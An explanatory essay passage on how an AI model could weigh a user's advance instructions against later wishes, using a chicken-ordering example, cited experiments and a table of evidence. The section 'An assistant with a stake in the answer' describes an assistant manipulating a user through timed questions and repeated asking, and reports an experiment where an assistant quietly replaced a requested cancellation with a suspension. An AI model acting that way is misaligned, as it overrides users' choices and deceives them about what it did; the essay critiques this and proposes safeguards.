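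But in April she may be too hungry to give the right answer. If she waives the instruction in a fifth of the cases where she ought to keep it, asking loses 1 + (0.7 × 0.2 × 3) = 1.42 points, and refusing is better after all. The same problem arises with asking again about any instruction that someone meant to override their later wishes.

Being able to cancel the order gives her until Friday to think, which should help if she only wanted chicken because she walked past a rotisserie. But the assistant could either order the chicken unless she cancels or hold the order unless she confirms, and Halpern's trials suggest that many people would accept whichever default it set. Some decisions also can't be made reversible. Refusing dialysis, for example, can't be undone once the patient has died, although a patient who starts it can stop later.

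For one chicken, placing an order she can cancel, with a brief reminder, seems reasonable unless she has said she wants a firm refusal. If she has, the assistant can refuse without doing her much harm, because she can still buy the chicken herself.

### An assistant with a stake in the answer

Suppose the assistant belongs to a supermarket that makes more money on meat. If the assistant follows her latest request, it could show her roast chicken recipes throughout March and then do as she asks. If it follows her advance instructions, it could ask for them just before dinner, when she is hungry and more likely to tell it to order whatever she likes. If the supermarket made more money on tofu, the assistant could ask right after she watches an upsetting film about slaughterhouses.

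It could also keep asking until she said "just order it". If she has a 30 per cent chance of saying so each time, independently of her earlier answers, the probability that she says it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A record that kept only her latest answer would omit the earlier refusals.

She may not notice any of this. In another part of Yang's experiment, the assistant quietly wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the letter, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale how much the assistant had questioned their decision, the group gave an average of 2.57, almost the same as the 2.52 from people whose assistant had done what they asked.

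Kanwal and Tran separate how an AI frames questions and options from the actions it chooses, because designers and institutions control the framing. As a safeguard, someone other than the assistant could therefore fix the wording and timing of the questions in advance, and the assistant could keep a dated record of every answer. If the assistant may have caused a person's preferences to change, her new wish shouldn't be enough to cancel an old instruction. She could hear the case for each choice from a friend, or from an assistant with nothing to sell.

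### Which recommendations rest on evidence

Most of the relevant experiments concern other decisions, so even the better-supported recommendations involve some extrapolation.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Don't mark an answer in advance | Evidence: randomised trials with real advance directives |
| Never silently replace what the user asked for | Evidence: Yang's experiment, with a scripted assistant and a simulated investment |
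| Save extra questions for decisions that matter | Evidence that asking reduces follow-through; inference about when it is worthwhile |
| Don't count reworded answers as independent | Inference: arithmetic, with experiments on projection suggesting that errors could be shared |
| Ask for a forecast, an instruction and a reason separately | Inference: nobody has tested whether this produces better instructions |
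| State the cause of the change in the question | Inference from experiments on wording |
| Give instructions a review date | Inference from changing treatment wishes and from simulations |
| Keep choices reversible when unsure | Inference: an argument about uncertainty, with no trial behind it |

The inferences could fail in practice. An instruction might come up for review just when the woman was most tempted to drop it, or she might get so used to the reminders that she approved them without reading them. If the assistant asked for her reasons, she might make one up on the spot, and the assistant might later drop a sound instruction because that reason had turned out to be false.
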